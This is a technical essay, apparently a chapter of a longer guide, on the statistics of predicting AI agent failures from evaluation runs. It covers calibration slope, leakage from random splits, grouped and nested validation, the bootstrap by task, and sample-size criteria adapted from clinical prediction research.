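The model ranks the three groups correctly and has an AUROC of 0.82. It is also well calibrated in the large, with an average prediction of 0.293 and an observed rate of 0.30. But the predicted log-odds are −8.83, −4.16 and 1.86, three times the observed values of −2.94, −1.39 and 0.62, so the calibration slope is one third. An evaluator who left the system unsupervised on the 40 tasks with low predictions would expect about three failures in 400 runs but would get 50.

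The Brier score is 0.173, better than the 0.21 for predicting 0.3 every time. The log loss is 0.695, worse than the 0.611 for the constant prediction, mainly because of the failures to which the model gave a probability near zero. Dividing every predicted log-odds by three would improve the Brier score to 0.145 and the log loss to 0.449. The AUROC would stay at 0.82, since the order of the predictions wouldn't change.

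The calibration slope is informative only on new data. Ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of 1 on the data used to fit it, because the fitting has already found the best multiple of its weighted sum. In the kidney study, the slope corrected for optimism, averaged over resampled datasets, was 0.51 with 100 patients and 0.78 with 300, and it reached 0.9 with 1,100. Pavlou and colleagues stress that the slope can vary considerably from one development sample to another, so an evaluator whose dataset is large enough for a good average slope may still get a poor model. A low slope doesn't prove overfitting, since the predictors may matter less among the new tasks.

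Repeated runs complicate the AUROC in particular. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split the usual pooled figure into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks

Here w is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs belong to the same task and the same AI model. The constructed example has 180 × 420 = 75,600 pairs, and at an intraclass correlation of 0.5 about 570 of them would come from the same task, so w is below 1%. In the researchers' collections it was below 0.1%. The pooled AUROC therefore measures almost entirely how well the predictive model separates hard tasks from easy ones. That is the right quantity for choosing which tasks to give a system, but an evaluator deciding whether to stop a run in progress needs the AUROC within tasks, which is always 0.5 for a predictive model whose predictors all describe the task.

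A model can also get better at ranking runs without its probabilities getting more accurate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, using a collection of 6,727 runs, started with a model that used only the outcomes of other runs of the same task, then added features of the current run. The pooled AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103.

### How random splits leak task identity

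The obvious way to get new data is to hold some back. An evaluator who holds back randomly chosen runs, however, will usually get a flattering result for new tasks. In the constructed example, the leak works as follows:

1. The evaluator shuffles the 600 runs, fits the model to 480 of them and tests it on the other 120. A typical task has eight runs in the fitting data and two in the test data.
2. All ten runs of a task have the same predictor values, and hardly any two tasks have instructions of exactly the same length. The word count therefore works as a label for the task.
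3. A flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, can fit a separate failure rate for each word count. If the task with 412 words failed in seven of its eight fitting runs, the model predicts a risk of about 0.88 at 412 words.
4. The two test runs of this task also have 412 words. They receive the same 0.88 and probably fail, so the test score is good.
5. A new task with 415 words would receive about 0.88 as well, even if it has nothing in common with the old one.

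If word count has no real connection with failure, a model that looks up each task's rate from eight earlier runs has an expected Brier score of 0.105 + 0.105/8 = 0.118 on the randomly chosen test runs. For a new task, it would look up the rate of an unrelated task, and its expected score would be 0.21 + 0.118 = 0.328. The constant prediction scores 0.21, so the random split makes the model look much better than the constant prediction when it is much worse on new tasks.

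Logistic regression with eight parameters cannot store 60 separate failure rates, so leakage affects it less. But if length happens to correlate with failure among the 60 tasks by chance, the same correlation appears in both the fitting runs and the test runs, so the test makes the correlation look real.

In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) collected 1,949 runs of 53 tests by 105 configurations of AI agents that operate microscopes. The configurations differed in language model, number of agents and other settings. When Johnson and Abshire left out whole configurations but kept every test in the fitting data, a random forest (a flexible model that averages many decision trees) predicted success with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.54 for logistic regression, a simpler model. When they left out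 whole tests, the forest's AUROC fell to 0.55, close to logistic regression's 0.53, because its advantage had come from identifying which test each run belonged to.

The 0.78 is still a valid estimate of how well the forest predicts a new configuration's results on familiar tests, which is worth knowing. The 0.55 is a low estimate of how well a forest could predict results on new tests, because the remaining predictors described only the agent. Johnson and Abshire suggest adding descriptions of the task, such as the tools it requires.

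*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) tests whether failures are easier to predict with features that record which earlier steps each step of a run relied on. One of its datasets resembles the constructed example, with 600 runs of only 35 coding tasks. Under random splits, the new features raised the AUROC by 0.085, and the gain appeared in all five repetitions of the split. When Zhao kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, the features lowered the AUROC by 0.011. On tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the same change reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028. Repeating a random split with different shuffles therefore doesn't prevent the leak, because each shuffle still puts runs of the same task in both the training and test data.

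Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* reviewed 62 papers that used repeated measurements to make predictions about people, and 28 split the data by record rather than by person. The median error rate was 5.6% in papers that split by record and 13.0% in papers that split by person. The papers covered different problems, so the way they split the data may not account for the whole difference.

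Leaky results can also look more reliable than sound ones. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding leaks, compared a guarded analysis with one that leaked in several ways. The leaky analysis had a higher AUROC (0.810 compared with 0.610) and a smaller standard deviation between test sets (0.024 compared with 0.063). In this comparison, the row-by-row split added only 0.035 to the AUROC, and predictors that contained information about the outcome added much more.

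### Leaving out whole tasks or systems

When fitting the model, the evaluator should leave out whatever will be new when someone uses it. If the model will predict further runs of the same tasks, the evaluator can leave out individual runs and keep the others. If it will predict results on new tasks, all runs of a task must stay together, in either the fitting data or the test data, which is called *grouped validation*. If it will predict results for new systems, the evaluator should leave out all runs of a system. If both the task and the system will be new, the test data should share neither with the fitting data.

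The groups sometimes need to be larger. Several tasks may be variants of one scenario, and if users will bring new scenarios, those variants belong in the same group. Likewise, if the next system will contain a new language model, leaving out one configuration at a time is too lenient when other configurations with the same language model remain. Baygin and colleagues discuss the same problem with hospitals, where leaving out each of three hospitals in turn gives three useful experiments but little information about hospitals in general.

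Testing on only one held-back group of tasks wastes data, so evaluators usually rotate the groups. In five-fold cross-validation by task, the evaluator divides the 60 tasks into five folds of 12, fits the model on 48 tasks, and predicts the runs of the other 12. The evaluator repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Every run then has a prediction from a model that was not fitted on its task.

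Random assignment may put most of the hard tasks in the same fold. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* avoids this by grouping tasks by how many of ten earlier runs succeeded (0–2, 3–7 or 8–10) and spreading each group evenly over five folds. It also spreads tasks from the same base scenario over the folds, so the results apply to new tasks in familiar scenarios. An evaluator interested in new scenarios would have to keep all tasks from each scenario in one fold.

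### Selection and tuning inside each fold

Keeping tasks together is not enough if the evaluator has already used all 60 to choose the predictors. Baygin and colleagues show this with 60 random labels and 10,000 noise features. No method can predict such labels with more than about 50% accuracy. Yet cross-validated accuracy was 93.3% when they first selected the most promising features from the whole dataset, compared with 51.7% when they repeated the selection within each fold using only the fitting data. An evaluator who extracts thousands of text features from 60 task descriptions faces a very similar risk of inflated accuracy.

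Some shortcuts do less damage than this. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 datasets. Using the held-out data to choose models, settings or random seeds inflated the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.045. Rescaling the predictors with averages from the whole dataset inflated it by less than 0.005. Baygin and colleagues caution that rescaling can matter more when folds are small. Ordinary software can repeat the rescaling in each fold, so there is little reason to do it on the whole dataset at once.

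An evaluator who chooses a model's settings from the data can use *nested validation*. Suppose the evaluator is choosing among ten strengths of shrinkage, which limits the size of the coefficients. For each of the five outer folds, the evaluator divides the 48 fitting tasks into four inner folds, compares the ten strengths on those, refits the model to all 48 tasks with the best one, and only then predicts the 12 tasks left out. This takes 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 fits, which is quick for a logistic regression. The result measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of strength. The evaluator then applies the same procedure to all 60 tasks to fit the final model.

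Baygin and colleagues also recommend shuffling the outcomes, rerunning the whole analysis and seeing whether performance drops to chance. When each task has ten runs, the evaluator should move its ten outcomes together to another task. Shuffling the 600 outcomes individually would make all tasks about equally hard, so the check would miss a leak of task identity.

### The bootstrap by task

Cross-validation fits each model to only some of the tasks. The *bootstrap* instead estimates the optimism of a model fitted to all 60. The evaluator

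1. draws 60 tasks at random with replacement, taking all ten runs of a task each time it comes up;
2. repeats the whole modelling procedure on this sample, including any selection and tuning;
3. measures the new model's performance on the bootstrap sample and on the original 60 tasks, and subtracts the second figure from the first;
4. repeats this perhaps 200 times, averages the differences, and subtracts the average from the apparent performance of the original model.

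If the bootstrap models average an AUROC of 0.83 on their own samples and 0.76 on the original tasks, the optimism is 0.07. An original model with an apparent AUROC of 0.80 then has a corrected AUROC of 0.73.

The bootstrap needs to draw whole tasks rather than single runs. A bootstrap sample of 60 tasks contains about 38 different ones, so accidental patterns vary between samples as they would between real evaluations. If the evaluator drew 600 single runs instead, almost every sample would include all 60 tasks. Patterns that came from the choice of tasks would then appear in almost every sample, and the estimated optimism would be far too low.

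Even when the bootstrap resamples whole tasks, the test in step 3 slightly overstates how well the model performs on new tasks, because the original data include the 38 tasks the model was fitted to. This matters most for flexible models, for which cross-validation by task is safer.

The same 200 bootstrap models also show how unstable each prediction is. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* recommends plotting each individual's predictions from the bootstrap models against the original prediction, with a band that covers the middle 95%. For a failure model, the plot would have one column of points per task. If the original prediction for a task is 0.3 and the band runs from 0.08 to 0.65, the prediction is too unstable to support an important decision.

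### What validation on 60 tasks can show

A correct procedure still gives a noisy estimate when there are few tasks. In the constructed example, a test fold has 12 tasks, 120 runs and about 36 failures. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, those runs carry about as much information as 22 independent runs with six or seven failures. In 95% of random groups of 12 tasks, the number of failures would be between about 13 and 59.

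Combining the predictions from all five folds helps, but the AUROC estimate is still imprecise. For a model with a true AUROC of 0.75, putting the effective sample size into a textbook formula gives a standard error of about 0.054. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.64 to 0.86, a range that includes both mediocre and very good models. Treating the 600 runs as independent would give an interval of 0.70 to 0.80. These figures are rough, but they show that 60 tasks are too few to tell which of two similar models is better.

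Zhao's results show the same gap. On tau-bench, the gain of 0.046 from the new features was clearly above zero when only the split of the runs varied. When Zhao resampled the tasks instead, the interval was −0.005 to 0.100, which includes zero. An evaluator interested in new tasks should report the interval from resampling tasks, because repeated splitting leaves the selection of tasks unchanged.

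Combining predictions from all folds can give an AUROC below 0.5 even when the predictions are uninformative rather than backwards, because folds with more failures get lower predictions. For example, if one fold has 50 failures and the other four have 130 failures in 480 runs, a model with no useful predictors predicts a risk of 0.27 for every run in that fold. For a fold with only 20 failures, the same model predicts 0.33. Balancing the number of failures across folds reduces this effect, as does averaging the AUROCs of the separate folds.

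When failures are rare, some folds may contain none, and AUROC is undefined for those folds. If the system failed in 2% of the 600 runs and those 12 failures came from four tasks, at least one of the five folds would contain no failures. Rare successes can cause a similar problem. Zhao could not calculate an interval for the dataset of 35 coding tasks because the agent had solved only five of them.

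*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) examined whether performance estimates become unreliable because the event rate is low or because the number of events is small. The researchers used records of about three million mental health visits, 0.92% of which were followed by self-harm within 90 days. From these they simulated datasets of 5,000 to a million visits with event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, creating 2,500 datasets for each combination of size, event rate and modelling method. They then compared each model's cross-validated performance with its performance on 1.6 million separate visits.

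The reliability of the AUROC depended on the number of events, not their rate. Once there were about 1,837 events, its bias was practically zero and its confidence intervals were accurate, however rare the events were. The reliability of sensitivity, the share of events that the model flags, also depended on the number of events, while that of specificity, the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, depended on the number of non-events. The Brier score, the accuracy and the share of flagged cases that turn out to be events depended partly on the event rate, even in large samples. For instance, always predicting the failure rate gives a Brier score of 0.0196 when that rate is 2% and 0.21 when it is 30%, so a score that looks excellent may only reflect how rare failures are.

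The figure of 1,837 is specific to the study by Minus and colleagues, which tested only a few sizes (the next smaller was about 920) and used models with 149 predictors. A failure model with eight parameters should need fewer events. But the constructed example has 180 failures, equivalent to about 33 independent ones, near the bottom of the range they studied. At that end, the choice of method made a large difference. With 5,000 visits and about 23 events, ordinary logistic regression had a true AUROC of 0.533, while ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, had 0.817.

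### Overfitting by the analyst

An analyst can overfit a dataset even after cross-validating every model correctly. Suppose the analyst tries 20 failure models, each with a true AUROC of 0.75 that is estimated with a standard error of 0.054. If the errors in these estimates were independent, the best model would score about 0.85 on average. Models tested on the same tasks share much of their error, but even with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the best model would still score about 0.80 on average. Reporting that score as the model's performance would overstate it by about 0.05.

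If the analyst can list the 20 models in advance, nested validation solves the problem, since choosing among them is another tuning step. Nested validation cannot account for ideas that came from looking at the results. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that, with small medical datasets, the developer has seen the data from the people left out, even if the algorithm was not trained on it. The commentary recommends either a test set kept apart from the beginning or a replication study registered in advance.

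Pre-specification means writing down the predictors, the type of model, the tuning method, the folds and the main performance measure before looking at the outcomes. In Zhao's study, the features describing how steps depend on each other raised the AUROC on one dataset by 0.142 with logistic regression and by 0.039 with boosted trees, but lowered it by 0.020 with a model that allowed curved relations. Without pre-specification, a researcher could have reported whichever result was most convenient.

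Zhao had also registered two predictions about whether the exact pattern of dependencies mattered. The first was that the real pattern would predict failure better than a scrambled version with the same number of dependencies, but the average difference over six datasets was −0.0003. The second was that the real pattern would beat a simple chain of steps by more than 0.02 on most of the datasets, but it did so on two. These failures are informative because Zhao registered the predictions in advance, so readers don't have to wonder how many other comparisons Zhao tried first.

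An untouched test set protects against overfitting from choices that nobody wrote down, but a small dataset has few tasks to spare for one. Setting aside 15 of the 60 tasks would leave 45 for fitting, and the standard error of the AUROC on the 15 would be about 0.11, so a true value of 0.75 could easily be measured as 0.6 or 0.9. With a dataset this small, it is usually better to use all 60 tasks with a pre-specified, nested procedure and to test the final model on tasks written later. If the evaluator changes the model because of that test's result, those tasks become part of the development data, and the next version needs new ones.

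## How many tasks and failures a model needs

Validation measures overfitting after the evaluator has collected the data and fitted the model, when it may be too late to write more tasks. A sample-size calculation predicts overfitting in advance. An evaluator with a fixed dataset can use the same calculation to decide how many predictors to include.

### Ten events per predictor

Medical researchers long relied on the rule that a model needs at least ten events for each predictor. An event is the outcome the model predicts, here a failed run. If most runs fail, the successes count instead, because the rarer outcome limits how much information the data contain. The constructed example has 180 failures for eight predictor parameters, or 22.5 each, which easily meets the rule. But if those failures provide only as much information as 33 independent ones, there are only about four per parameter.

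Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, trace the rule of ten events per predictor to a 1996 study by Peduzzi and colleagues. According to the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the simulations behind the rule tested how accurately researchers could estimate a model's coefficients, rather than how well the model predicted. Shamsutdinova and colleagues cite later studies of prediction that found a model needs 10 to 20 events per predictor to limit overfitting, 20 to estimate the AUROC accurately, and only five if the predictors are weakly correlated and the analyst shrinks the coefficients.

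These numbers differ partly because a strong predictor can be detected with fewer failures than a weak one. Rules that count only events and predictors ignore this. Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023) say in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model using multinomial logistic regression* that no evidence supports such rules.

### From expected overfitting to a sample size

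Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed a calculation to replace the rule. It starts from a formula that Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie published in 1990:

S = 1 − p/LR

S is the shrinkage factor, an estimate of the calibration slope that the model will have on new data. The number of candidate predictor parameters is p, not counting the intercept. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits its own data than a constant prediction does:

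LR = 2 × (ln L_model − ln L_null)

L_model is the probability that the fitted model gives to all the observed outcomes together, and L_null is the same probability for a model that always predicts the overall failure rate.

A predictor unrelated to failure still improves the fit a little by chance. With enough independent runs, each useless parameter adds about 1 to LR on average, so eight useless parameters would give an LR of about 8 and an S of about 0. If a model with eight parameters had an LR of 80, chance would account for about a tenth of it, and S would be 0.9.

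p must include every parameter the evaluator considers. If an evaluator tries all eight parameters and keeps the two that seem to work, the final equation has only two coefficients, but p is still 8 because each of the eight could have seemed to work by chance.

Before collecting data, the evaluator doesn't know LR, but can express it through the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how well a model fits. The steps are:

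1. The apparent R², measured on the fitting data, is 1 − e^(−LR/n), where n is the number of independent runs. Therefore LR = −n × ln(1 − apparent R²).
2. Overfitting makes the apparent R² too high. The calculation takes the R² on new data, written simply as R², to be S times the apparent value, so the apparent value is R²/S.
3. Putting both into the formula for S gives 1 − S = −p/[n × ln(1 − R²/S)].
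4. Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = p/[(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

The usual target for S is 0.9. Suppose the evaluator in the constructed example expects an R² of 0.15. At a failure rate of 0.3, this means that the model's log loss on new tasks would be about 0.530, compared with 0.611 for the constant prediction. If the predicted log-odds are normally distributed, with the same spread among failed and successful runs, it also corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. The calculation is then

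n = 8/[(−0.1) × ln(1 − 0.15/0.9)] = 8/(0.1 × 0.1823) = 439

A model with eight parameters needs 439 independent runs, or about 55 per parameter. At a failure rate of 0.3, those runs would include about 132 failures, or about 16.5 per parameter.

A study of coronary artery disease, *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, used the same R² and target in a version of the calculation for survival data. Its 32 parameters required 1,756 people, again about 55 per parameter. The disease was less common than failure is in the constructed example, so those people would have only 183 events, or 5.7 per parameter. If the evaluator in the constructed example instead expected an R² of 0.05, eight parameters would require 1,400 runs with 420 failures, more than 50 per parameter. The required number of events per parameter can therefore be well below or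 far above ten.

### Two further criteria

The second criterion limits the optimism in the model's fit. The Cox-Snell R² cannot reach 1 when outcomes are only success or failure. Its maximum depends on the failure rate and is 0.705 when 30% of runs fail. Dividing R² by its maximum gives Nagelkerke's R², which does run from 0 to 1. Riley and colleagues allow a difference of at most 0.05 between the apparent Nagelkerke value and the value corrected for optimism. This is the case when

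S ≥ R²/(R² + 0.05 × maximum R²)

For the constructed example, S must be at least 0.15/(0.15 + 0.035) = 0.81. Putting 0.81 into the formula for n gives 206 runs, fewer than the first criterion requires.

The second criterion is stricter than the first when the expected Nagelkerke R² is above 0.45. The systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* gives an example with 19 parameters, a Cox-Snell R² of 0.356 and an event rate of 18.5%. The first criterion requires 378 participants, the second 488 and the third 232.

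The third criterion concerns the overall failure rate, φ. To estimate it within a margin of δ either way, with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96/δ)² × φ(1 − φ)

With a failure rate of 0.3 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 323 runs. The minimum sample size is the largest of the three results, here 439.

### Applying the criteria to repeated runs

The formula assumes independent runs, but the constructed example has ten correlated runs per task. An evaluator who counts all 600 rows as independent would wrongly conclude that the dataset passes all three criteria, with enough data for ten parameters. All eight parameters in the model describe the task. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, a useless parameter of this kind adds about 5.5 (the design effect) to LR instead of 1, because the standard calculation treats the ten runs of each task as separate evidence.

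The formula for S then becomes 1 − 5.5 × p/LR. Solving it as before gives the same equation for n, except that n is now the effective sample size, 109, which is the number of runs divided by 5.5. At 55 effective runs per parameter, 109 effective runs support just under two parameters. A model with all eight parameters has an expected S of about 0.70, below the target of 0.9.

The evaluator could easily miss this after fitting the model. The LR from all 600 rows would be about 145, and about 44 of that would be due to chance. The uncorrected formula subtracts only 8, so it gives an S of 0.94, which looks excellent.

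More runs of the same tasks would hardly help. Even with unlimited runs, 60 tasks provide no more information than 120 independent runs, which is enough to support 2.2 parameters. The next table shows how the requirements change with the strength of the predictors. It assumes eight parameters, an S of 0.9, a failure rate of 0.3 and an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the number of parameters that the existing 60 tasks can support.

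| Expected R² | Approximate AUROC | Independent runs needed | Tasks needed, with ten runs each | Parameters for 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 1,400 | 770 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 680 | 374 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 439 | 242 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 319 | 176 | 2.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 198 | 109 | 4.4 |

These figures use only the first criterion. The third requires at least 323 independent runs, or 178 tasks with ten runs each, however few predictors the model has. The 60 tasks are therefore too few even for a model that predicts the same failure rate every time, because the margin of error for that rate is about 0.09, above the target of 0.05. An evaluator who has only these 60 tasks should choose one or two parameters before looking at the outcomes. Human working time, the only variable in METR's model, is an obvious candidate. Domain alone would use three parameters.

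Putting an effective sample size into the formula is an approximation. The relevant correlation is what remains after the predictors explain some of the differences between tasks. If they explain 15% of the total variance, all of it between tasks, the remaining correlation is 0.35/0.85, or 0.41. The effective sample size rises to 127, which supports 2.3 parameters. Counting each task as a single observation, as Baygin and colleagues do for claims about new people, would support only one parameter. The practical advice is much the same in each case. A predictor that varies between runs of one task, such as a prompt setting, needs a separate calculation.

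Published guidance on clustered data, in which observations fall into groups, comes mostly from studies of patients in several hospitals. *Prediction models in multicenter studies* (Wynants, Van Huffel and Van Calster, 2015) extends the guidelines on events per variable to such studies and uses the residual intraclass correlation to measure how much hospitals differ. Clustering is a much smaller problem in these studies than in an AI evaluation. *Prediction models for clustered data*, which tests models on simulated patients from 100 hospitals, sets the correlation at 0.05 on the log-odds scale. In the constructed example, a correlation of 0.05 between runs would give a design effect of only 1.45, and the 600 runs would support seven parameters. Many medical predictors, such as age, also differ between patients in the same hospital.

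Hospital early warning scores are a closer match, because they often use many sets of observations from each patient. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a review, counts events per variable by patient as well as by observation. It recommends that researchers report how many patients and how many observation sets had the event, and how many did not. An evaluator can similarly report the number of tasks with at least one failure and the number of failed runs. The phrase "effective sample size" can mislead readers of this literature, because the reporting guideline for clustered data uses it for the smaller of the two outcome counts. In the constructed example that would be 180, with no correction for repeated runs.

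### Errors when predictors are strong or weak

The formula underestimates the sample size needed when a model separates failures from successes very well. Pavlou and colleagues say the sample may need to be 20% larger than the formula gives at an AUROC of 0.8, 50% larger at 0.85 and twice as large at 0.9.

The formula for S works well when runs contribute similar amounts of information about the coefficients. A run with a predicted risk of π contributes in proportion to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a risk of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a risk of 0.01. A model that discriminates well gives many runs a risk near 0 or 1, so the contributions vary widely and the formula overestimates S. Pavlou and colleagues correct for this by entering a lower AUROC. At an event rate of 10%, they replace 0.85 with 0.804, which increases the required sample size by 42%.

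Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, tested the formula on thousands of simulated scenarios. For each scenario, they calculated the sample size needed for an S of 0.9, generated 250 datasets of that size, fitted a model to each and measured its calibration slope on a million new cases. They also tested sample sizes from a simulation-based method by Pavlou and colleagues. The table gives the average slope in the median scenario.

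| AUROC | Slope with the formula | Slope with the simulation method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.65 | 0.935 | 0.902 |
| 0.65–0.70 | 0.913 | 0.901 |
| 0.70–0.75 | 0.890 | 0.901 |
| 0.75–0.80 | 0.867 | 0.900 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 0.843 | 0.900 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 0.815 | 0.901 |

The formula is nearly right at the constructed example's AUROC of 0.74. It is slightly cautious for weaker models, such as those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, which had an AUROC of about 0.6 on new tasks. The error matters more for a model that pools many systems, such as Ge and colleagues' model, which had an AUROC of 0.840 on SWE-bench Verified. All the simulated cases were independent, so these results don't test the correction for repeated runs.

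Once the evaluator has the data, the bootstrap estimates S more accurately than 1 − p/LR does. It averages the calibration slopes, on the original data, of models fitted to bootstrap samples. In half of the scenarios that Pate and colleagues simulated, the bootstrap's average error was below 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the formula.

### A good average can hide poor models

A sample large enough for an average slope of 0.9 can still produce many poor models. Pavlou and colleagues simulated models with an AUROC of 0.7 and an event rate of 10%, using samples large enough for a median slope of 0.9. They considered a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 acceptable. About 80% of the models with 20 predictors had an acceptable slope, compared with 73% of those with 12 and 54% of those with four. Models with fewer predictors did worse because the calculation gives them smaller samples. To make 80% of the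 models with four predictors acceptable, the sample had to be 2.7 times as large.

They also give an approximate formula for the variance of the slope between datasets:

variance = s²/[2φ(1 − φ) × n × z²] + 2s²/(n − 2)

Here s is the expected slope, φ is the event rate, and z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability equal to the AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.74, z is about 0.65.

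With 439 independent runs and eight parameters, the standard deviation of the slope is about 0.12. If the slopes are roughly normally distributed, about 65% of such models would be acceptable. Raising this to 80% would take about 720 independent runs, or 396 tasks with ten runs each. With the 109 effective runs in the constructed example, only about 20% of models with eight parameters would be acceptable. Using two parameters raises the expected slope to 0.9, but only a little over 40% of models would be acceptable, even if those two parameters predicted as well as all eight. These figures depend on approximations for the variance and the effective sample size, but they suggest that dropping predictors cannot make a model fitted to 60 tasks reliable.

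### Simulating the planned evaluation

Simulation can replace the formula when an evaluator wants a high probability of a good model, rather than good performance on average, or plans to use a method other than ordinary logistic regression. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that works for any modelling method. The evaluator specifies the predictors, their joint distribution and a reference model to treat as the truth. A program then draws thousands of datasets of a given size, fits the planned model to each and applies every fitted model to the whole simulated population.

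The researcher can then choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% probability of a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, or a 90% probability that the AUROC is less than 0.025 below that of the reference model. Statisticians call this probability *assurance*. The software package *pmsampsize* applies the formula, while *samplesizedev* and *pmsims* use simulation. Shamsutdinova and colleagues, who wrote *pmsims*, leave the extension to hierarchical data for future work.

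An evaluator with repeated runs may therefore have to write the simulation. For the constructed example, it could work like this:

1. Draw predictor values for 60 tasks from a larger list of task descriptions, which the evaluator can compile without running anything.
2. Calculate each task's log-odds of failure from an assumed equation, then add a random amount that is the same for all ten runs of the task. The size of these random amounts should give an intraclass correlation of 0.5.
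3. Simulate ten runs of each task and fit the planned failure model, including any selection or tuning.
4. Apply the model to several thousand simulated new tasks and record the calibration slope and AUROC.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, then try again with 120 and 240 tasks.

This approach treats the tasks as groups from the start, so the evaluator doesn't need the design effect. It can also include unequal numbers of runs, or predictors that vary within a task. But the assumed equation may be wrong, so it makes sense to try weaker and stronger versions of it. Flexible methods such as random forests may need far more data than logistic regression, so a sample size calculated for logistic regression may be too small for them.

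### Guessing R² and checking the guess

Both the formula and the simulation depend on how well the evaluator expects the model to predict, which is hard to know before building it. A similar model from an earlier evaluation is the best guide, but there may not be one. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, a study of depression, had this problem and used a recommended default, a Nagelkerke R² of 0.15. At the study's expected relapse rate of 20%, this is equivalent to a Cox-Snell R² of 0.0945.

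In the constructed example, the same default gives a Cox-Snell R² of 0.106 and a minimum of 640 independent runs, so 600 runs would be slightly too few even if each came from a different task.

*Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* tested this default in simulations with ten predictors. When all ten were related to the outcome, the R² on new data was higher than the assumed value in all 500 repetitions, so the default was conservative. It may not be conservative for a failure model, because an AUROC of 0.6 on new tasks corresponds to an R² of only about 0.026 at a failure rate of 0.3. A model with eight parameters would then need about 2,700 independent runs, or nearly 1,500 tasks with ten runs each.

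The kidney-injury study by Legha and colleagues shows how strongly the formula's sample size depends on the assumed AUROC. They assumed an AUROC of 0.78, based on an earlier study, and the formula gave a minimum of 342 patients for their six predictors. But the AUROC in their full dataset was only 0.67, and they needed 1,100 patients to reach a slope of 0.9. For an AUROC of 0.67, the formula gives 994 patients, which is fairly close. If they had assumed an AUROC of 0.60, they would have planned for 2,931 patients, far more than they needed to reach that slope.

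Legha and colleagues determined how many patients their model needed by checking it as the data accumulated, which they call a sequential approach. They put the patients in random order and started with the first 100. After every further 100, they refitted the model, estimated its performance with 200 bootstrap samples, and plotted the results as a learning curve. To avoid stopping on a lucky result, they required the model to meet the target at two consecutive checks.

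They also measured the uncertainty in each patient's predicted risk. The 95% interval was 0.36 wide on average with 100 patients and 0.12 with 1,000. It took 1,500 patients to narrow it to 0.1. For real studies, they recommend starting with at least the number needed to estimate the overall risk, which was 220 in their case.

An evaluator can follow the same procedure, adding tasks rather than runs. If the first 60 tasks give a corrected slope of 0.7, the evaluator might write 20 more, run each ten times, refit the model and check again with a bootstrap that resamples tasks. The evaluator should add tasks in random order, because a learning curve that starts with all the easy tasks is a poor guide to what the next batch will add. Since the slope from any single dataset is uncertain, the evaluator should set the target and batch size before starting.

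### Few failures or none

A model needs more runs when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, the maximum Cox-Snell R² is only 0.178, and the default, 15% of that maximum, is 0.027. Eight parameters would then need 2,656 independent runs, with about 53 failures. The third criterion also needs a narrower margin of error. Only 31 runs would satisfy the usual margin of 0.05, but an estimate of 2% plus or minus five percentage points is useless. A margin of one percentage point requires 753 runs.

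If no run fails, the evaluator cannot fit a failure model, because a constant prediction of zero already matches every outcome. The evaluator can still put an upper limit on the failure rate.

If each run fails independently with probability q, the probability that all n runs succeed is (1 − q)^n. When no run has failed, the 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability is 0.05, since a higher failure rate would make n successes less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

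If the system in the constructed example had succeeded in all 600 runs, applying the rule to runs would give an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%. This limit is correct for new tasks only if every task has the same failure rate. Applying the rule to tasks gives 3/60, or 5%. This limit holds for any distribution of failure rates, including the worst case, in which the system always fails on a few tasks and never fails on the rest. The evaluator might have missed those few tasks when choosing the 60, and repeating the 60 would never reveal them.

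The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. If the tasks' failure rates followed a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the limit would be about 1.7%. But an evaluator can't estimate the correlation from runs that all succeed, and would have to take it from other evaluations. Without such evidence, 5% is the safer figure to report.

The rule also applies to further runs of a single task, although with only ten runs the exact calculation is better than the approximation. A task that has succeeded in all ten runs could still have a failure rate as high as 26%.

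Running more tasks fewer times each gives a much tighter upper limit on the failure rate for new tasks. If the evaluator ran 300 different tasks once each and all of them succeeded, the limit would be 1%, with half as many runs as the evaluator used on the 60 tasks.

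## Shrinking the effects of predictors

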